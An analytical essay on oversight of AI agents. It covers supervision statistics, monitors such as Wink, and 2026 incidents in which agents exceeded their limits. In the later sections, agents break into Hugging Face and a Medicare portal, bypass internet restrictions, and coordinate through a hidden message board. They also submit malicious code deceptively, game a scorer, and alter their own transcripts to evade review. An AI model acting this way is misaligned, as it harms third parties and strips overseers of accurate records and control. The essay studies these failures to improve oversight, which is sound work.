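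The median makes supervision look closer than it was, because a long stretch contains more of the agent's work than a short one. If 999 stretches average one minute and the thousandth lasts 45 minutes, that one stretch accounts for more than 4% of the agent's working time. To estimate detection delay, an overseer needs to know how much of the work happens in long stretches, and the median gives little information about that.

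The person may also take a while to respond after the agent stops. SyFI TraceLab, which analyses records of coding agents, found that about 80% of waits for a person's next message ended within five minutes for Claude and 70% for Codex. About 4% of waits for Claude and 5% for Codex lasted more than an hour. This delay is less worrying than a late review of a working agent, because an agent that is waiting can't drift further.

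### Approvals, interruptions and questions

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of stretches of work, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

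Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check actions in advance and experienced users let the agent work until something needs their attention. Other explanations are also plausible. Someone who approves every command can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

The comparison may also partly reflect who kept using the product. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before reaching 750. An uninterrupted stretch could also mean either that the user followed the work closely and was satisfied with it, or that the user was away.

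Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and the counts leave out the times it should have asked but carried on.

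People who approve each of an agent's actions may not examine them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous ones users approved. The website Hyrax describes, secondhand, a more direct test in which people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and didn't get worse as the session went on.

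The classifier is part of auto mode, Anthropic's own product, so an independent test would be more convincing. Still, the decline among human reviewers is a problem for any schedule that requires approval at every turn. Hyrax also reports that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual prompts. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

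In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans. For many users, a classifier model now reviews each action before it runs, instead of a person, and can block it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions eventually triggers a prompt to the user. The February study describes supervision before this change.

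### What the API sample can't show

The API data cover many kinds of agent, but in less depth. About 73% of the sampled tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, where an agent is likely to take the most steps. Claude classified the calls, and when Anthropic checked some by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the figures as upper limits.

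Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that rate applied to a single agent, a rule requiring approval for every irreversible action would interrupt it about once in 125 tool calls. The rate will vary widely between agents. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and an agent that answers customers' emails would take irreversible actions much more often. Even at 0.8%, the sample of 998,481 calls would contain about 8,000 irreversible ones, although some may have been simulated.

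Anthropic has no reliable way to link API requests into sessions, so the researchers can't tell how many turns an API agent took between human inputs. The company also can't see whether a customer reviews the agent's work later in another system. Because the researchers sampled individual calls, an agent that makes thousands of small file edits counts for far more than one that completes its job in three calls. The data come from one model provider and end in early 2026.

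### A monitor that reads runs at Meta

Wink automates the review. Before building it, Nanda and colleagues read hundreds of coding runs that Meta's developers had marked with a "Dislike" button. They then used language-model classifiers to look for the same problems in about 42,800 runs sampled over five weeks.

| Problem | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Not following instructions | 15.95% |
| Repeated tool failures | 14.02% |
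| Unrequested changes | 6.62% |
| Loops | 5.21% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% |

The researchers required the classifiers to have at least 80% precision, so as many as a fifth of the flagged runs may have been false alarms. The figures also leave out any problems the classifiers missed. The pattern also varied by model. Runs with Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than runs with Sonnet 4.5 (13.19% against 18.69%) but got stuck in loops more often (3.59% against 2.18%).

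Wink starts a review at a fixed interval, which was five steps in one of the live tests. At that interval, counting as in the date-fixing run, the next review starts zero to four turns after a problem begins, or two on average. The agent keeps working while the reviewer reads, and Nanda and colleagues don't report how many steps it takes meanwhile. If a review lasts as long as three turns of work, advice arrives three to seven turns after the problem begins, assuming the first review detects it. Loops can take longer to detect, because one of the signs Wink checks for is three or more identical or similar tool calls in a row.

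In the date-fixing run, a review would start at turn 25, two turns after the mistake, and its advice would arrive at turn 28, early enough to prevent most of the wasted work. But if the agent deleted the shared database at turn 26, the advice would arrive two turns too late, even if the reviewer understood the problem perfectly. A synchronous review, like the one in the Cadence experiments, could prevent the deletion.

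Another language model read the 15 steps after Wink's advice and judged whether the agent had recovered. It classified 90.93% of 5,194 runs with one intervention as recovered, and 79.07% of 5,360 runs with several. In a manual check of tens of runs, its precision was 85.71%. If that precision holds for the whole sample, about 78% of the runs with one intervention were correctly classified as recovered, though the model may also have missed some recoveries.

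These rates don't show how many agents would have recovered without help. A separate test with reviews every five steps gives a better comparison. Wink found a problem in 18.61% of reviews when it only detected problems and in 15.14% when it also gave advice, a relative reduction of about 19%. This reduction can't be compared directly with the recovery rate, because advice can't prevent the first problem in a run, but it suggests that Wink's effect is much smaller than "90% recovery" implies.

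The researchers also ran a 15-day trial in which half of the live traffic used Wink. The rate of failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers intervened 4.2% less often. Agents also ran for 4.3% less time, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison before and after deployment. The researchers didn't report whether the finished code was more often correct, so engineers may have intervened less because the agents made fewer mistakes or only because fewer of the mistakes were visible.

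Users don't see the advice that Wink inserts. This avoids distracting them, but an engineer may not learn that the agent ignored an instruction and needed correcting. When the agent had drifted from its instructions, Wink's advice sometimes led it to stop and ask the user how to proceed. Nanda and colleagues regard the extra exchanges as a drawback, although those interventions were justified. These exchanges may be the most useful result for an overseer worried about broken constraints.

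### Long runs that mostly succeeded

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) gives evidence against treating a long run as a sign that an agent is stuck and needs review. In 347 runs of DunCrew, an agent system for tasks such as software development and web research, runs of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% of all runs. For the last 246 runs, software called Governor checked the agent's steps against a set of rules and added advice to the model's input when a rule was triggered. One rule, meant to end long runs, applied from step 12, but Deng switched it off because of this result.

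Part of this result is survivorship bias, because the long group excludes any run that failed by step 15. Failed runs in DunCrew averaged 7.1 steps and successful ones 8.8, and the failures clustered at short to medium lengths. The high success rate among long runs therefore doesn't show that working longer made an agent more reliable.

But an overseer at turn 15 also sees only runs that have lasted that long, so the 97.4% success rate is the relevant figure for them. Length was a poor warning sign in DunCrew. Reviewing every long run would have found a failing one about once in 38 reviews, compared with about once in 13 for runs chosen at random.

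The figure is uncertain. If it means 38 successes in 39 runs, for example, the true rate could be below 90%. Governor also assisted many of the long runs, and some of them might have failed without it. The paper's step counts are inconsistent too. It gives an average of 8.7 steps across all 347 runs, but averages of 22.2 before Governor's introduction and 14.0 after it, even though those two groups make up the same 347 runs. "Fifteen steps" may therefore not correspond to 15 turns as other studies count them.

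Survivorship bias also makes Governor look more effective. Runs in which a rule fired succeeded 96.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% of runs in which none did. But Deng notes that when runs without a rule firing failed, they mostly did so within the first few steps, before any rule could apply. One of the most common rules, for example, needed 12 exploratory steps in a row, so it could never fire in a run that failed at step five.

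Failed DunCrew runs tended to end early, but in 2,000 public runs of SWE-agent on software faults, failed runs were longer on average, at 30.1 steps compared with 16.0 for successful ones. A length limit could help with an agent like SWE-agent, but developers would have to check which pattern their own agent follows. The order of actions was also related to success in both systems. DunCrew runs that went from planning to exploring and straight back to planning succeeded 83.3% of the time, and successful SWE-agent runs were nearly twice as likely as failed ones to follow an edit with a test.

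### OpenAI's long-running agents

OpenAI introduced its monitor of whole trajectories after pausing internal use of a long-running model that had repeatedly worked around restrictions. To test the monitor and other new safeguards, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported in July 2026 that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all low severity. It gave no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The replays couldn't reproduce the original runs exactly, so the model may sometimes have behaved differently for reasons unrelated to the safeguards.

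The missed actions show how much depends on the severity rating. In one case, the model explored other live machines without a good reason and tried and failed to reach some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command did nothing only because it timed out, and an overseer with important work running there might have rated it as serious.

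OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later, but that finding is only as reliable as the monitor's ability to detect it. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt users less often without weakening it. When the monitor pauses a session, the system still relies on the user to read the record carefully.

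OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that over the previous six months its researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. The agent itself may have taken much more or less time. A classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

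The figure suggests that many long tasks benefit from a person's help before the end. It doesn't show how many would have failed without that help, because an intervention could be a vital correction or a minor change of mind. It also doesn't show when people intervened, or whether the agent had asked them to.

Agents do so much work that it is difficult to read their records closely. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. At that rate, a researcher who spent one hour a day reading their agents' records would have to cover about 25 hours of agent work in that hour. OpenAI estimates that by May 2026, 70.2% of individual users outside the company had given its agents a task that would take a person more than an hour.

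### Logged, read by a model, read by a person

A complete log lets an overseer investigate after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't add to coverage until somebody reads it. Reports also need separate figures for model and human review, since a company could have a model read every run while its staff read almost none.

| Activity | Logged | Read by a model | Read by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
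| Coding agents at Meta (Nanda and colleagues) | All steps of a run | 10% of daily runs to measure problems; runs in half of live traffic during the trial | Hundreds of disliked runs, and tens to check the judge; no share given |
| Claude through the API (Anthropic) | Tool calls and their context | A sample of 998,481 calls; no share given | No share given; a person was involved in at most 73% of calls |
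| OpenAI's long-running model (OpenAI) | Actions in a session | The whole trajectory of a monitored session; no share of sessions given | No share given |

Of these records, only Meta's give the share of activity that a model read. The 50% in the trial is a share of traffic, and a run could continue after Wink's last review, so the share of turns read was probably somewhat lower. Anthropic's 73% comes closest to measuring human reading, but it measures whether a person was involved in the conversation, and that person may never have looked at the tool call. Privacy rules also prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data, so they had Claude read it.

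People could read only a small part of this activity. Meta's 10% sample contained about 8,000 runs a day, which implies about 80,000 a day in total. At five minutes per run, reading them all would take more than 800 people working full time, and reading just the sample would take more than 80.

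## Incident reports and the time before anyone noticed

Records of everyday use rarely show how long an agent misbehaved before its developer found out. Incident reports sometimes do, because investigators work back from the damage, dating the events that led to it. In each of four cases from 2026, an agent that OpenAI or Anthropic was training or testing reached systems or services meant to be off limits.

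The table separates discovery, when the developer learns what its agent did, from disclosure, when the developer tells outsiders. Disclosure can come weeks later.

| Case | Conduct began | Developer found it | What prompted the discovery | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 8 July (break-in from 11 July) | 20 July | A security alert on 19 July, then contact with Hugging Face | 21 July |
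| OpenAI agent and an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | A review of old runs, begun after the Hugging Face case | To the agency on 10 September, to the public on 24 September |
| Anthropic's evaluation incidents | April, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Unknown | Unknown | By 25 September |

The dates for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. Most of the Medicare dates come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts in order.

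The other two cases have large gaps. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the misconfigured tests back to April. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports only that Anthropic "recently discovered" the access. The disclosure came between 91 and 120 days after the first test, but Anthropic may have found the problem at any point in between.

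In the September case, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's restrictions on internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and had reported the incident by 25 September, so it discovered the incident within five days at most. It also paused training and tool use for its top models, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*.

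The Hugging Face and Medicare cases show that serious conduct can go unnoticed for days or weeks, but not how often this happens, because the table includes only cases that somebody found and made public. It leaves out conduct that nobody has found yet, which may include the longest delays. It may also leave out conduct that a monitor stopped within minutes, since there would have been little to disclose. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

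### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) explains that the model was supposed to answer from published statistics. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in UTC), the model tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then gained access to non-public files on a portal that another agency, Services Australia, runs for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

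Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the Medicare breach when it happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the government will investigate why its own systems missed it. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face break-in led it to review its billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, counting from the date in Australia.

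The breach went undiscovered for 54 days. OpenAI then took another 29 days to email Services Australia, and the public found out 14 days after that, 97 days after the breach. The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from the breach to the email, counting from 18 June. Reviewing the agent more often could not have shortened the 29 days between the discovery and the email. During that time, Services Australia had no warning of the weakness the agent had used, and so no reason to repair it. Its staff then took almost 36 hours to notice the email, which had gone to an inbox they checked once a day.

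OpenAI had kept enough of a record to reconstruct the incident, but the main problem before August was that nobody had read the relevant part or recognised what it showed. A competent review when the run ended could have found the breach much sooner, though only a check before the action could have prevented it.

The late review also got at least one important detail wrong at first. On 10 September, a month after documenting the incident, OpenAI told Services Australia by email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its public statement of 28 September, relayed by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. In both accounts, OpenAI says it found no access to individual patients' records.

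### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access. Some began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages, and agents later used that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

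Staff at OpenAI had noticed related conduct weeks earlier.

| What agents did | Began | OpenAI noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left messages for one another on the internal service | 12 May | Around 26 May | About two weeks |
| Took administrator control of that service | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |

The table leaves out the most important warning. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents in the same kind of test and saw that the agents were using the internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it down. Responders rebuilt the service after finding that the agents had gained administrator control. The leaders responsible for incident response still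 didn't know about the message board or understand why the messages mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The difference between missing a sign and failing to act on it matters for a review schedule. The 27 June alert came 14 days before the break-in, which was early enough to act on. So the catch rate *p* in the earlier formulas would also have to include the chance that the reviewer understands the sign and passes it to someone who will stop the run.

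The final discovery was partly luck. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether any OpenAI data had been affected. The alert of 19 July was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies worked out that they were probably looking at the same attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

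Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrative access to several groups of servers. A daily review, held at a time unrelated to the attack, would have had at most a 54% chance of falling within that period.

OpenAI claims that its current monitor, which reads models' reasoning and sequences of actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. At the time, such monitoring mostly covered internal coding agents rather than research runs. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the attack closely. An earlier alert would not have been enough if staff had again decided to let the test continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The suspicious activity on 27 June was real, so that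 rule would have pointed towards a pause.

The incident also provides a little evidence for reviewing agents that have used a lot of tokens. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board if they were allowed to reason for longer or had hard tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. It might therefore be useful to review a run of this kind when it has used many tokens without finding a solution. OpenAI didn't test such a trigger, and the figures don't show whether it would have fired before or after an agent joined the board.

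### Reading the record of 1,200 agents

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their report.

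They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. They also received about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the agents' reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long. Even if they averaged only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to finish them.

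The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computation. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One summary, for example, didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code under an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

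On their first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received a broader set of 1,196, and they revised their report substantially. They now understood that "PHASEONE", a label that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent. They had previously thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. A later agent with almost the same name had assigned work to many of the others. An overseer who samples only the most suspicious parts of a record could make the same kind of mistake.

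With the larger set, Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the order of events, show how the agents had divided up the work and attribute about 95% of the agents to an internal research model. They could also infer that the agents were trying to pass tasks that were often impossible, and had apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's own report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, so the two accounts differ on its purpose even though the agents' reasoning was available.

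The investigation could not establish which review schedule would have prevented the attack. OpenAI set the period under study, and the parties agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. That scope did not include how well the safeguards worked. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

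Some of the record was also false. The agents believed, incorrectly, that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to alter them. In about 7% of the transcripts, at least one recorded tool call differed from what the agent had done. All the examples the researchers found were small trials and easy to spot. They saw no agent succeed in deleting its earlier history, but they couldn't rule it out, partly because agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems after the study period. A reviewer who waits until the end to read everything depends on a record that the agent could have altered at any point in the run.
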